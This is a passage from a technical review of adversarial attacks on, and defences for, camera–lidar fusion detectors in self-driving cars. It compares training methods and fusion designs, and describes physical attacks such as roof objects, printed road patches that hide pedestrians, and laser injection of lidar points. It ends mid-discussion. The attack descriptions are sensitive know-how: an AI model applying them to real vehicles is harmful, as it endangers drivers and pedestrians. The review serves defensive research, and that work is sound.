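Only the camera records $z_1$, such as colour, and only the lidar records $z_2$, such as depth. Both record $z_3$, which might be the rough outline of an object. The weights $\beta$ measure how much each kind of information matters. A linear fusion model can take the shared information from either sensor, with weight $g_1$ on the camera's copy and $g_2$ on the lidar's. The model makes no errors on clean data as long as $g_1 + g_2 = \beta_3$.

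The split matters when one sensor is noisy. Independent random noise with variance $\sigma^2$ produces an expected squared error of $\sigma^2(\|\beta_1\|^2 + \|g_1\|^2)$ if it affects only the camera, and $\sigma^2(\|\beta_2\|^2 + \|g_2\|^2)$ if it affects only the lidar. Moving weight from the camera's copy of the shared information to the lidar's therefore makes the model less sensitive to camera noise but more sensitive to lidar noise.

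For example, let the three weights be 1, 2 and 3, and let the noise variance be 1. The best split then depends on which noise the model trains with:

| Noise during training | Weight on camera's copy | Weight on lidar's copy | Error with noisy camera | Error with noisy lidar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 0 | 3 | 1 | 13 |
| Lidar only | 3 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Both at once | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.25 | 6.25 |
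| Whichever single input does worse | 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

Training with camera noise makes the model take all the shared information from the lidar. The model then becomes very robust to bad camera data but very vulnerable to bad lidar data. Training with lidar noise has the reverse effect. A real fusion network might shift its reliance between inputs in a similar way. The model fits the results for AVOD, which improved on one input and got worse on the other, but it cannot explain why the YOLO detectors often got worse on the attacked input as well.

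### Kim and Ghosh's remedy

Kim and Ghosh concluded that training should minimise the error from the worst single corrupted input:

$$L_{\mathrm{worst}} = \max\big\{L(y, f(x_1+\delta_1, x_2)),\; L(y, f(x_1, x_2+\delta_2))\big\}$$

Here $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the camera and lidar data, $f$ is the fusion model, and $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are the corruptions. They proved that in their linear model, training with noise on both inputs at once can never do better than their objective by this measure, and often does worse. In the example, it gives a worst error of 6.25, while their objective gives 5. The proof assumes independent noise of equal strength and a model that stays perfect on clean data, and no real detector meets those conditions.

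They tested the idea on AVOD with 3,712 training and 3,769 validation frames from KITTI. Every second training step used clean data. In the other steps, their method made one copy of the scene with a noisy image and another with noisy lidar points, ran the network on both, and updated it on the copy with the higher loss. A version that needed less computation alternated which input was noisy. The noise was strong, with a standard deviation of about 191 colour levels for the image and 0.15 metres for each lidar coordinate.

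These are the AP values for 3D car detection at KITTI's moderate difficulty, from the version of AVOD that averages camera and lidar features:

| Training | Clean data | Noise on the worse single input | Noise on both inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data only | 72.74 | 41.84 | 26.35 |
| Noise on both inputs at once | 66.68 | 52.72 | 47.71 |
| Alternating between inputs | 67.61 | 57.61 | 56.24 |
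| Worst single input | 67.10 | 62.14 | 55.41 |

Training on the worst single input raised AP by 20 points when one sensor was noisy, nearly twice the gain from training with noise on both. It did better than training with noise on both even when both inputs were noisy, which Kim and Ghosh attribute partly to the limits of averaging the features. On clean data, AP barely changed for easy cars (76.28 compared with 76.41) but fell by more than 5 points at moderate difficulty, although Kim and Ghosh say the method preserves performance on clean data.

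The worst-input method's advantage was smaller when AVOD stacked the two sets of features instead of averaging them. Kim and Ghosh trained this version on clean data and then retrained only its later layers with noise. When tested with noise on the worse single input, the worst-input method had an AP of 55.12 at moderate difficulty, compared with 54.50 for training with noise on both inputs. For easy cars, training with noise on both did better, at 68.21 compared with 64.39. These results fit the theory poorly, because the linear model describes fusion by stacking. The reason may be that the feature extractors were not retrained and so could not adapt.

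Random noise is also a much weaker test than an attack. Suppose a model adds up 10,000 pixel values, each with a weight of 0.01. Random changes with a standard deviation of one level mostly cancel out, so the sum typically changes by about 1. An attacker who moves every pixel by one level in the harmful direction changes the sum by 100. A network that copes with noise of 191 levels may therefore still fail against an attack of 2 levels.

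In an appendix, Kim and Ghosh analyse one-step attacks on a linear classifier. They argue that ordinary joint adversarial training protects against single-input attacks as well as their own objective does if the contributions that only one sensor can make are fairly well balanced. But their solution does not guarantee this protection. With weights of 1, 2 and 3 again and a budget of $\epsilon$, an attack on both inputs lowers the score by $6\epsilon$ however the classifier divides the shared information between the sensors. Joint training therefore does not favour a split of 2 and 1, where an attack on either sensor lowers the score by $3\epsilon$, over a split of 0 and 3, where a lidar attack lowers it by $5\epsilon$. They did not test adversarial attacks on deep networks, and named this as a direction for later work.

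### Joint training helps a little

If single-input training makes a network rely on the input that isn't attacked, attacking both inputs during training might help. Wang and colleagues tried this and got better results than with single-input training. YOLO-Early beat its ordinary version under both whole-image and whole-sweep attacks, though Wang and colleagues describe the improvement as not especially striking. YOLO-Late became more robust to whole-sweep lidar attacks but remained worse than its ordinary version under camera attacks.

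Under lidar attacks inside car boxes, every jointly trained YOLO detector had a lower mAP than the fusion detector without adversarial training. As with single-input training, this may largely reflect lower accuracy on clean data, because this attack reduced the ordinary detectors' mAP so little. It is still a poor result for a defence, since points on the car itself are the ones an attacker could most plausibly influence.

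AVOD gained more from joint training. It was about as robust to lidar attacks as after lidar training alone, and far more robust to camera attacks than the lidar-trained version. In their supplement, Wang and colleagues conclude that training on one input can protect that input, but that protecting the whole detector requires joint training. This is more favourable than their conclusion in the main paper that joint training fails to improve robustness significantly. The difference seems to come from the detector. The case against adversarial training is strongest for 2D detectors with depth maps and weakest for AVOD, which most resembles a detector that a self-driving car would use.

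Joint training, which attacks both inputs simultaneously, is closer to the baseline that Kim and Ghosh argued against than to the remedy they proposed, although Wang and colleagues present it as that remedy. Kim and Ghosh's own method corrupts one input at a time and trains on the worse case. The weak results for joint training therefore don't refute their proposal, and might count in its favour. The adversarial version of their method would be easy to test on the same detectors by making a camera attack and a lidar attack for each scene and updating on whichever raised the loss more. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (2022) reports that a related approach improved robustness without degrading performance on clean data, with object detection on KITTI among its tasks, but that approach also changes how the network fuses its inputs.

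### Attacking only the cars

The location of the training attacks made a large difference. Joint training on attacks inside car boxes almost always gave better results than on whole-input attacks, even when the test attack covered the whole image or sweep. This is surprising because a detector usually best resists the attack it trained on. Training on attacks inside car boxes also reduced accuracy on clean data less and, in single-input training, did less harm to the other input.

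Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. An attack on the whole image changes the road, the buildings and the sky as well as the cars, so the network learns to cope with a background that no real attacker would produce. Their 2020 experiments fit this explanation, since moving only the background points fooled a lidar-only classifier almost as easily as moving the whole cloud. The classifier evidently used the surroundings to decide whether a car was present, so a network that learns to rely less on them loses some useful evidence.

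A simpler explanation may be that attacks inside car boxes are weaker. They keep the same budget per pixel but change far fewer pixels, so they may distort the training less. If so, a whole-image attack with a budget of half a level might work just as well. Wang and colleagues did not vary the training budget in this way, so their results can't separate the effect of the attack's location from that of its strength.

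### Stickers, spoofed points and roof objects

Tu and colleagues object that separate changes to the image and the lidar points may be inconsistent. This objection applies more to joint attacks than to single-input ones. A printed sticker on a car door changes the colours in the image and hardly alters the car's shape, so an attack on the camera alone can be physically consistent. Spoofing can also add lidar points without changing the image. The harm that single-input training does to the other input is therefore a practical concern, even if the perturbations in these tests are not.

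Wang and colleagues counter that an object on a car's roof is highly visible. That matters if someone has time to notice the object and intervene, but a passing vehicle has to detect the car within seconds, before anyone inspects its roof. The attacks in the YOLO and AVOD tests are harder to see but require access to the data inside the vehicle, and an attacker with that access might delete the detector's output instead. The roof object is therefore a more convincing example of a likely attack.

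But realism doesn't settle whether adversarial training works. The success on roof objects and the failure on pixel and point changes can both be real, because the second task is much harder. The roof object is one fixed design that a detector can learn to recognise, while the perturbations in the YOLO and AVOD tests are new for every scene. Other work suggests that networks readily learn to cope with a particular visible pattern. In *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026), camouflage cut the detection score of the camera-only detector BEVFormer-base from 0.618 to 0.191, and fine-tuning on 500 camouflaged samples brought it back to 0.615.

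### Could the experiment itself be at fault?

One-step training is unlikely to explain the poor results on camera attacks, although it can produce a network that resists one-step attacks and still fails against PGD. The camera-only YOLOv4 became more robust after adversarial training, so the general approach can work on these images.

Weak training attacks are a better explanation for the lidar results. Each empty pixel in the depth map copies the nearest lidar point, so moving a point can make some pixels suddenly copy a different point, and the gradient at the starting position does not reflect this. A single step of up to 0.3 metres may therefore miss the most harmful change, and the network would then train on weak attacks. Wang and colleagues left the adversarially trained lidar-only detector out of their comparison because it performed poorly, so there is no equivalent check for lidar.

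Misleading gradients could also make the ordinary detectors look more robust to lidar attacks than they are, which would make the comparison unfair to the adversarially trained ones. The evidence is mostly against this. When a network's gradients are misleading, attacks made on another network often work better than white-box attacks, but here the two kinds of lidar attack were equally ineffective. All these networks used depth maps, though, so they might have shared the same problem.

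Another possible cause is too little training. The YOLO detectors learned from scratch on a tenth of Waymo's frames, and adversarial training usually needs more data than ordinary training because the network must handle every permitted change to a scene as well as the scene itself. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, though, so using a tenth of them probably removed much less than nine tenths of the variety. The adversarial runs lasted 25 epochs (passes through the training data), compared with 300 for ordinary training. Wang and colleagues also tried a slower schedule that ran until the network stopped improving, but it did not improve robustness.

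In the KITTI experiments, each YOLO detector started from the weights it had learned on Waymo, and the results were mostly the same. But those weights came from the same limited set of frames, so the experiments are only a partial check on whether a shortage of data explains the failures. A larger dataset might help fusion detectors in particular, because they have to learn how two inputs relate as well as how to resist attacks on each.

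The small test sets mainly make small differences hard to judge. For a yes-or-no result near 50 per cent, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points with 202 independent frames and 4.6 with 118. These figures are only a rough guide to the uncertainty in mAP, because a frame can contain several objects and comparing two detectors on the same frames removes some of the noise. Chance could easily produce or hide a modest gain from joint training. It is much less likely to explain the large loss of lidar robustness after training on whole-image attacks, a loss that also appeared on KITTI.

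Differences between training runs may matter more than the number of test frames. If two ordinary YOLO detectors with different random starting points differ widely under attack, a comparison between one ordinary network and one adversarially trained network could come out either way by chance. The harm to the other input is probably not due to chance, because it appeared in many separately trained networks. The ranking of early and late fusion after joint training could be, and establishing it would take several training runs of each.

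## The case for changing how the two inputs are combined

Adversarial training changes a network's weights but not its design. Several research groups think that some failures under attack come from the fusion step, and that training on more adversarial examples will not fix them. The evidence is convincing for a few specific failures, but it is weaker as a case against adversarial training because the most successful new fusion design is itself trained on attacks.

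### Image features on the wrong lidar points

After adversarial training, MMF, the detector that Tu and colleagues tested, missed far fewer cars, but most of the false detections remained. Some of these phantom vehicles appeared far behind the object on the car roof. Tu and colleagues trace them to the step in which MMF looks up the image features for each lidar point. If the match is off by a few pixels, a point on a distant wall gets features that belong to the roof object. These features can be strong enough to dominate after fusion, so the detector reports a vehicle at the wall's distance.

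A few pixels are enough because near and far things often lie side by side in an image. Near the image centre, two directions an angle $\theta$ apart are $f\tan\theta$ pixels apart, where $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 720 pixels and an angle of 0.4 degrees, the separation is 720 × 0.00698, or about 5 pixels. Suppose the roof object is 20 metres away and a wall is 70 metres away. A lidar beam that misses the object by 0.4 degrees, or about 14 centimetres, travels another 50 metres and hits the wall, yet the resulting point lands only about 5 pixels from the object in the image.

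Tu and colleagues give two reasons why such mismatches happen. The first is that each feature in an image network depends on a patch of pixels, so the object affects features outside its outline. If the patch is 50 pixels wide, a feature centred 5 pixels from the object still depends on some of the object's pixels.

The second source of error is timing. The camera captures its image in an instant while the lidar scans continuously, so the vehicle has moved between the image and many of the lidar points. Turning is the main problem for distant points. A vehicle that turns at 10 degrees a second rotates by half a degree in 50 milliseconds, which shifts a point by about 6 pixels however far away it is. With a gap of 5 milliseconds, as in nuScenes, the shift is under 1 pixel. Better synchronisation could remove much of the timing error, but it would not stop features from spreading.

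Tu and colleagues conclude that fusion should account for 3D geometry, the surrounding scene and the time of each lidar point. They did not build such a detector, so their explanation is based on pictures of the corrupted features rather than a test. It is also unlikely to explain every false detection. When they attacked a lidar-only detector, which has no pixels to mismatch, false detections were nearly as common as in MMF (10.70 per cent of tests on XENITH, compared with 11.77).

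Better alignment is possible, at least when the misalignment comes from a fault. A small error in the recorded position or angle of a camera gives pixels the wrong depth, so a detector like BEVFusion puts their features in the wrong part of its bird's-eye grid. *GraphBEV* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with one module that also considers the depths of neighbouring points and another that corrects the remaining offset between the camera and lidar grids. It outperformed BEVFusion by 8.3 per cent on misaligned data. *GraphBEV++* (2026) adds alignment modules to BEVFusion and two other camera–lidar detectors, UniTR and BEVFormer-M.

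These modules are designed to handle calibration errors. A roof object can corrupt nearby features even when the calibration is perfect, so better alignment would probably remove only some of the distant false detections. Attacking a detector with and without the modules would show how many they remove.

### When the image overrides the lidar

In AVOD, the 3D detector from Kim and Ghosh's noise tests, a bad image can have too much influence. Park, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Sensor Adversarial Traits*, attacked it through the camera image alone, with full access to the network. To hide an object, they repeatedly lowered the confidence of the best remaining box around it while keeping the change to the image small. This worked on 94 per cent of 10,920 vehicles from KITTI. Attacks that created a phantom vehicle succeeded 89 per cent of the time. A single patch designed to work on any vehicle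 hid 64 per cent of them, while patches of random noise hid none.

To find out why, Park and colleagues gave AVOD the image from one scene and the lidar data from another, using every combination of 600 scenes. Judged against the lidar data, AVOD still correctly identified 91 per cent of the objects. It evidently relied mostly on the lidar, yet a crafted image could override the lidar data.

Simple averaging, a common way to fuse features in AVOD, does not check whether the two inputs agree. A detector that uses it can still find a car when the image is unrelated to the scene, yet miss the car when an attacker alters the image. Suppose a positive feature value is evidence for a car, and the lidar feature is 1. An unrelated image might give a feature of 0, so the average is 0.5 and the detector still finds the car. If an attacker lowers the image feature to −3, the average is −1 and the detector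 misses the car.

Park and colleagues then tried four defences:

| Training and fusion | Vehicle hidden | Phantom vehicle created |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AVOD | 94% | 89% |
| Training on distorted images, such as fog and snow | 92% | 85% |
| Kim and Ghosh's worst-input training | 87% | 81% |
| Worst-input training and a new fusion layer | 80% | 39% |
| Adversarial training | 63% | 51% |

Kim and Ghosh also proposed the new fusion layer, which they call a latent ensemble layer. Averaging combines each channel of the camera features with the same-numbered lidar channel, even if the two represent different things. The latent ensemble layer instead learns which channels to mix and in what proportions, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights towards zero. Features that only one sensor can supply are then more likely to be preserved after fusion.

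In Park and colleagues' results, this layer cut the success rate of phantom-vehicle attacks from 81 to 39 per cent, outperforming adversarial training. Adversarial training was the best defence against attacks that hide vehicles. Neither defence made AVOD safe, and both lowered its AP on clean data. The adversarial training was a preliminary version of a method for image detectors, and Park and colleagues expect a better algorithm to give more protection.

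Kim and Ghosh's tests with random noise suggest that the new layer partly substitutes for robust training. When noise was added to whichever single input hurt accuracy more, replacing averaging with the layer raised AVOD's AP for moderately difficult cars from 41.84 to 53.95 without any training on noise. After worst-input training, however, averaging did slightly better than the layer, at 62.14 against 60.39.

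### Learning which input is the odd one out

A more ambitious approach is to have the network identify which input an attacker has changed and ignore it. Karren Yang and colleagues developed this idea in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*. They start with a network that has been trained on clean data and has a separate feature extractor for each of its $k$ inputs. They then add a small "odd-one-out" network that compares the features and outputs $k+1$ probabilities, one for each input having been altered and one for all the inputs being clean.

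The odd-one-out network learns by minimising

$$L_{\mathrm{odd}} = -\log o(z)_{k+1} - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\log o(z_i^*, z_{-i})_i$$

averaged over the training data. Here $z$ is the set of clean features, $z_i^*$ is the feature from input $i$ after an attack, $z_{-i}$ are the clean features from the other inputs, and $o(\cdot)_i$ is the probability that input $i$ is the altered one. With three inputs, each scene gives four cases: one clean and three with a single attacked input. A network that guesses gives the right answer a probability of 0.25 each time, so its loss is 4 × 1.39 = 5.5. If it gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 each time, the loss falls to 0.42.

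A new fusion layer then uses these probabilities as weights:

$$z_{\mathrm{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{k+1} o(z)_i\, e_i(z)$$

Each $e_i$ is a small network that fuses the features from every input except $i$, while $e_{k+1}$ fuses the features from all of them. If an attacker changes the camera image and the odd-one-out network gives the camera a probability of 0.94, the fusion that leaves out the camera gets 94 per cent of the weight. The attacked image can still affect the result through the other 6 per cent.

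In each training step, PGD attacks the complete network through one input at a time. The update minimises $L_{\mathrm{odd}}$ together with the ordinary detection loss on the clean scene and the attacked versions. This is still adversarial training, but it leaves the feature extractors fixed and trains only the odd-one-out network and the fusion step, which together hold about 3.3 per cent of the parameters in the driving experiment.

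That experiment was 2D detection on KITTI with three inputs: a camera image, a depth map made from lidar points, and a second depth map estimated from a pair of cameras. The attacks used ten steps of PGD and a budget of 16 levels out of 256, eight times the camera budget with which Wang and colleagues trained. These are the AP values for cars at medium difficulty:

| Fusion method | Clean data | Camera image attacked | Lidar depth attacked | Stereo depth attacked |
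|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked features, ordinary training | 93.5 | 14.3 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Latent ensemble layer, robust training | 71.4 | 4.0 | 6.8 | 9.4 |
| Learned weight for each input, robust training | 89.4 | 57.2 | 46.5 | 41.6 |
| Odd-one-out network | 90.6 | 85.1 | 87.8 | 89.8 |
| Detector that never receives the attacked input | – | 90.4 | 93.2 | 92.8 |

The ordinary detector failed almost completely when one of its three inputs was attacked, so the two clean inputs gave it little protection. The odd-one-out version identified the attacked input in at least 93 per cent of cases and came within about 5 points of a detector that never received that input.

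The design's advantage seems to come from spotting the bad input. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) report in *Supplementary Materials* that using a random odd-one-out network in the same design reduced AP for cars to 17.9 under camera attacks and 1.8 under lidar attacks.

These results would probably not carry over in full to a camera–lidar 3D detector, partly because the three inputs in this experiment are unusually interchangeable. On KITTI's 2D task, detectors that used only one of them had an AP for cars between 87.0 and 92.9, so a network can ignore an input and lose little accuracy. In 3D detection, a network that ignores its lidar data loses its only direct measurement of distance.

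A detector with only a camera and a lidar also has no third sensor to help show which is wrong when the two disagree, though an attack may leave recognisable traces in the features. The KITTI detector has a stereo depth map as a third input, but that comes from cameras too. An attacker who puts a misleading pattern on a car could corrupt both the image and the stereo depth, making the lidar appear to be the one that is wrong.

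### Is it better than adversarial training?

Yang and colleagues prefer their method to end-to-end adversarial training, which updates the whole network, because theirs needs less computation and should preserve accuracy on clean data. For driving, they base this preference on general experience with adversarial training rather than a direct comparison on KITTI.

The one direct comparison that Yang and colleagues report is on a different task, in which a network decides from video, audio and text whether a film reviewer's opinion is positive or negative:

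| Training | Clean data | Audio attacked | Video attacked | Text attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end adversarial training | 61.23% | 74.38% | 70.34% | 69.94% |
| Odd-one-out network | 82.03% | 73.18% | 69.94% | 66.13% |

The adversarially trained network was slightly more accurate under attack and much less accurate on clean data. Strangely, it did better under every attack than on clean data, although attacks are supposed to make performance worse. Its training may have included too little clean data. Adding clean examples is a standard remedy, so the 21-point gap on clean data may be due more to this particular training run than to adversarial training in general.

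Yang and colleagues also did not test their odd-one-out network with adversarially trained feature extractors. Their extractors stay as vulnerable as before, and the whole defence depends on identifying the attacked input. Adversarial training might limit the damage when the network makes a mistake, but it might also make the attacked features look more normal and so harder to spot.

### Training for missing and noisy sensors

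Sensors also fail without an attacker. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (Yu, Tao and colleagues, 2022) simulates seven such faults in nuScenes and Waymo data. Three affect the lidar: a frozen sweep, a narrow field of view, and objects that return no points. The other four are a frozen image, a missing camera, dirt on the lens, and a camera that has moved out of position.

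The benchmark includes a clear case in which the fusion design causes the failure. When Yu and colleagues removed all the lidar points, three fusion detectors found no objects, even with perfect images. One of these, MVX-Net, projects each lidar point onto the images and attaches the image features found there to the point, so without points it cannot use the images. Training cannot fix this unless the design also gives the camera another route to the output.

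Yu and colleagues also tried to make MVX-Net more robust by fine-tuning it on a mixture of clean and faulty data. They chose at random whether to keep each training example clean or apply one of the faults. They kept some examples clean because training only on faulty data greatly reduced performance on clean data.

The researchers first fine-tuned on most of the faults separately. Fine-tuning on a narrow lidar view barely helped with that fault, raising mAP on nuScenes from 17.6 to 18.4, and cut mAP on clean data from 61.0 to 54.2. Fine-tuning on missing cameras raised mAP for that fault from 32.7 to 45.1 and hardly changed clean performance. The final mixture therefore contained equal shares of frozen images, missing cameras and misplaced cameras, with no lidar faults.

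| MVX-Net on nuScenes | Clean data | Camera faults | Lidar faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 61.0 | 44.3 | 26.4 |
| After fine-tuning | 59.4 | 49.1 | 24.6 |

The detector became more robust to camera faults and slightly less robust to lidar faults. The changes were smaller on Waymo, with a gain of 1.2 points for camera faults and a loss of 0.5 for lidar faults. Yu and colleagues also report an overall gain of 3.4 points on Waymo, which is hard to reconcile with those two figures because an average cannot rise by more than the part that rose most.

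Training on frozen or missing images is meant to handle sensor faults rather than attacks. Such images contain no pattern designed to mislead the network, so learning to cope with them is much easier than learning to resist PGD. Park and colleagues' result for distorted images is consistent with this, since training on fog, snow and similar effects reduced the success rate of attacks that hide vehicles by only 2 percentage points.

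### Attackers who know about the defence

Supporters of adversarial training can reasonably reply that a consistency check is one more piece of software for an attacker to fool, and that if the check is a neural network, the attacker can use gradients to fool it. Test results for a consistency check therefore mean little unless the attacker in the test knew about the check.

An obvious way to stop phantom vehicles is to discard any candidate box that contains no lidar points. Park and colleagues assumed that the detector already did this and limited their attacks to places where the check would not apply. The attacks still succeeded 89 per cent of the time.

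Testing against attackers who don't know the defended network can also make a weak defence look strong. In another of Yang and colleagues' experiments, networks had to recognise what people were doing in kitchen videos. A defence that learns a weight for each input recognised 56.9 per cent of the verbs when the attack on the video frames was generated using a separate, video-only network, but only 26.0 per cent when the attack targeted the defended network itself. The odd-one-out network's score fell only from 58.0 to 48.0 per cent.

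By this standard, the odd-one-out defence is the best supported of the fusion changes, because the KITTI attacks also accounted for the complete defended network. However, those attacks maximised the detection error. A stronger attack might first try to make the odd-one-out network identify an untouched input as the altered one, so that the detector discards good lidar data and relies on the altered image.

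The evidence for the latent ensemble layer is weaker. Park and colleagues do not say whether they made new attacks for each defended version of AVOD, so the low success rate for phantom vehicles might partly reflect attacks that were not designed for the defended network. In Yang and colleagues' KITTI tests, where the attacker did know the defence, a detector with this layer did worse under camera attack than one with no defence. The two detectors and their training differed, so this result casts doubt on the layer but does not refute its benefit. It is also unclear whether the adversarial training results for AVOD and MMF came from attacks made for the defended networks.

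Researchers continue to recommend consistency checks. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five camera–radar systems and propose that future designs compare the sensors and adjust how much they rely on each one. They also note that adversarially trained networks can fail against new kinds of attack. In their tests, they changed one sensor's data at a time, which is the case consistency checks handle best.

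A roof object is harder for such a check to handle because both sensors correctly record the same thing. The check would have to detect that the lidar features still indicate a car while the image features no longer do, and then select which to rely on. Yang and colleagues tested only digital attacks on one of three inputs, and left physical objects and simultaneous attacks on several inputs to later work.

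## Whether the camera or the lidar branch is easier to attack

An attacker who can only put an object or a printed pattern in the scene usually does more harm through the camera. Attacks on the lidar become very effective once the attacker can inject points into its data. Detectors also differ, and one that withstands image attacks well may be weaker than another under lidar attacks. Almost all the evidence comes from detectors without adversarial training, and such training could change which branch is easier to attack.

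### Optimising an object through one branch

Tu and colleagues compared the branches of MMF by optimising versions of their rooftop object with gradients from the lidar branch alone, the camera branch alone, and both together. In *Adversarial Attacks on Camera-LiDAR Models for 3D Car Detection* (2021), Abdelfattah, Yuan and colleagues ran a similar comparison on two public detectors, EPNet and Frustum-PointNet. EPNet is a fusion detector that adds image features to the lidar points at several stages. Frustum-PointNet is a cascaded detector that finds cars in the image and then searches the lidar points behind each 2D box.

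| Object on the roof | MMF, KITTI | MMF, XENITH | EPNet, KITTI | Frustum-PointNet, KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random object (MMF) or grey sphere | 7.64% | 9.17% | 5.45% | 24.39% |
| Optimised for the lidar | 10.11% | 15.33% | 5.91% | 34.24% |
| Optimised for the camera | 28.43% | 49.59% | 48.64% | 42.8% |
| Optimised for both | 34.68% | 49.76% | 63.19% | 55.60% |

The figures for MMF include false detections as well as missed vehicles, while the others include only missed vehicles. A harmless object sometimes makes a detector fail too, so the fairest measure is the increase over the first row. On MMF, optimising through the lidar branch added 2 percentage points on KITTI and 6 on XENITH, while optimising through the camera branch added 21 and 40.

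The MMF test favours attacks through the camera in two ways. The simulated lidar points have positions but no colours, so lidar gradients can adjust only the object's shape, while camera gradients can also adjust its 24,000 colour values. Every version of the object also appeared in both sensors' data, so shaping the object with camera gradients changed the lidar points too, which may account for some of the camera attack's success.

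The EPNet test avoids both problems. Abdelfattah and colleagues gave each of the mesh's 162 corners one colour, so the attacker could change 486 colour values and 486 coordinates. For the camera attack, they kept the object a sphere and optimised only its colours, which left its lidar points the same as those of the grey sphere. The success rate rose from 5.45 to 48.64 per cent. For the lidar attack, they kept the object grey and optimised only its shape, which gave a success rate of 5.91 per cent. This is the clearest evidence that a rooftop object fools the detector mainly through the camera.

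Changing the shape of a grey object had almost no effect, but changing shape and colour together added nearly 15 points over colour alone. EPNet may be able to find a car from whichever input still looks normal, in which case an attacker gains by corrupting both. A simpler possibility is that the combined attack had a larger area to colour. The 80-centimetre sphere covered about 0.5 square metres of the camera's view, while the adjustable object could be up to 1.2 metres wide and 0.8 metres tall, almost twice that area. The extra success may therefore have come partly through the camera.

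Frustum-PointNet was much easier to disturb through the lidar. A plain grey sphere hid nearly a quarter of the cars, probably because the network was trained on small regions of lidar data that contained little besides a car. The ranking of the two branches also depends on the metric. The colour attack hid more cars overall, but the shape attack reduced AP further for the easiest cars, to 37.36 compared with 50.71. For the hardest cars, the colour attack reduced AP further, to 31.07 compared with 39.10. In these tests the object appeared only in the attacked sensor's data, so the colour attack's results exclude any harm from the object's lidar points.

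Adding a camera protects against lidar attacks. Tu and colleagues' lidar-only detector failed in about a third of tests on each dataset, far more often than MMF did against the lidar-optimised object. But an object designed to attack both sensors succeeded more often against MMF than a lidar attack did against the lidar-only detector, although the difference was clear only on XENITH, where the rates were 49.76 and 32.60 per cent. On KITTI they were 34.68 and 33.23 per cent, so the camera made little difference to the attacker's best result.

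### A printed pattern and unchanged lidar data

Cameras are usually less useful than lidar for 3D detection. *Fusion Is Not Enough* (Cheng, Choi and colleagues, 2023) collects figures in which BEVFusion has an mAP of 33.3 with cameras alone, 57.6 with lidar alone and 66.4 with both. Random errors in the lidar data hurt fusion detectors considerably more than random errors in the images. These results might suggest that an attack on the images alone would achieve little, since the lidar still shows where everything is.

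Cheng and colleagues tested six fusion detectors with patches that changed only the camera images. Two of the six are separate designs from different groups that share the name BEVFusion. Zhu and colleagues also tested one of these, BEVFusion-MIT, and the other is BEVFusion-PKU. In one experiment, the patch was a 1-metre square on the back of a vehicle driving ahead. In another, it measured 2 by 2.5 metres and lay on the road 7 metres in front of a car waiting at a traffic light.

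| Detector | Confidence in the vehicle, no patch | With patch on the vehicle | mAP, no patch | With patch on the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | 0.655 | 0.070 | 75.8 | 75.9 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.658 | 0.110 | 80.7 | 80.8 |
| UVTR | 0.894 | 0.189 | 85.0 | 86.2 |
| PointAugmenting | 0.734 | 0.177 | 72.4 | 71.6 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.714 | 0.219 | 88.6 | 55.3 |
| BEVFusion-PKU | 0.712 | 0.168 | 82.4 | 35.3 |

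In all six detectors, the average confidence in the patched vehicle fell below 0.3, the minimum for a box to count as a detection. The mAP for the other objects in the scene hardly changed. The lidar data still showed the whole vehicle, but this did not keep the confidence above the threshold.

The road patch affected only the two BEVFusion detectors, but badly. BEVFusion-PKU's AP for pedestrians fell from 99.0 to 24.2, even though the attack changed neither the pedestrians' pixels nor their lidar points. An attack like this could hide people who were not there when the attacker made the patch.

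Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to the image backbone, the network that extracts image features. Both BEVFusion detectors use Swin Transformer, in which distant parts of an image can influence each other's features. TransFusion, DeepInteraction and UVTR use ResNet, which builds its features from small neighbourhoods of pixels. In these three detectors, a pattern on the road therefore has less effect on the features of a pedestrian several metres away.

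To check this, Cheng and colleagues retrained BEVFusion-MIT with a ResNet backbone and mapped where it was vulnerable. The mapping method optimises a perturbation of the whole image together with a mask that sets the perturbation's strength at each location. A penalty on the mask keeps it strong only where the perturbation greatly lowers the detector's confidence. With ResNet, the vulnerable areas were more concentrated on objects. They did not report repeating the road attack on the retrained detector, so it is unknown how much protection the new backbone gives.

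These results show that attacking the camera alone can be enough, but they come from very few scenes. The vehicle experiment used one target in a clip of 260 frames, and the road experiment used one clip of 490. The researchers made each patch with the first half of the clip's frames and tested it on the second half. The patch on the vehicle supposedly covered about a ninth of the vehicle's rear. That would make the rear about 9 square metres, more like a truck's or a bus's than a car's.

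Distance also limits the attack. A larger road patch, 3 by 5 metres, reduced BEVFusion-PKU's mAP by 59 per cent at 9 metres but by less than 1 per cent at 10. Patches on vehicles can work at longer distances if they are big enough. In a driving simulator, a 1-metre square lowered DeepInteraction's confidence in a vehicle 15 metres away by 78 per cent, while a half-metre square lowered it by only 4 per cent.

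Cheng and colleagues also printed a road patch and photographed it with three people standing roughly where pedestrians had stood in 30 nuScenes frames. They replaced the front-camera images in those frames with their photographs and kept the original lidar data. BEVFusion-PKU's average confidence score for the pedestrians fell from 0.672 without the patch to 0.217 with it. The colours evidently survived printing and photography well enough for the attack to work, but no vehicle drove past the patch with both sensors running.

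Cheng and colleagues did not attack the lidar, so their experiments cannot show which branch of these detectors is easier to fool.

### A few extra points and an unchanged image

Yang, Ji and colleagues (2023) ran the opposite experiment in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion Model in Autonomous Driving*. They added lidar points above a car's roof, left the image unchanged, and tried to make MVX-Net miss the car. They assumed an attacker who hides by the road and fires a laser at a passing vehicle's lidar.

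Points injected by a laser have to lie on the lidar's beams, which have fixed vertical angles. Each beam can have at most one injected point, since it usually records only its strongest reflection. The laser equipment is also limited to injecting points across a horizontal angle of about 10 degrees.

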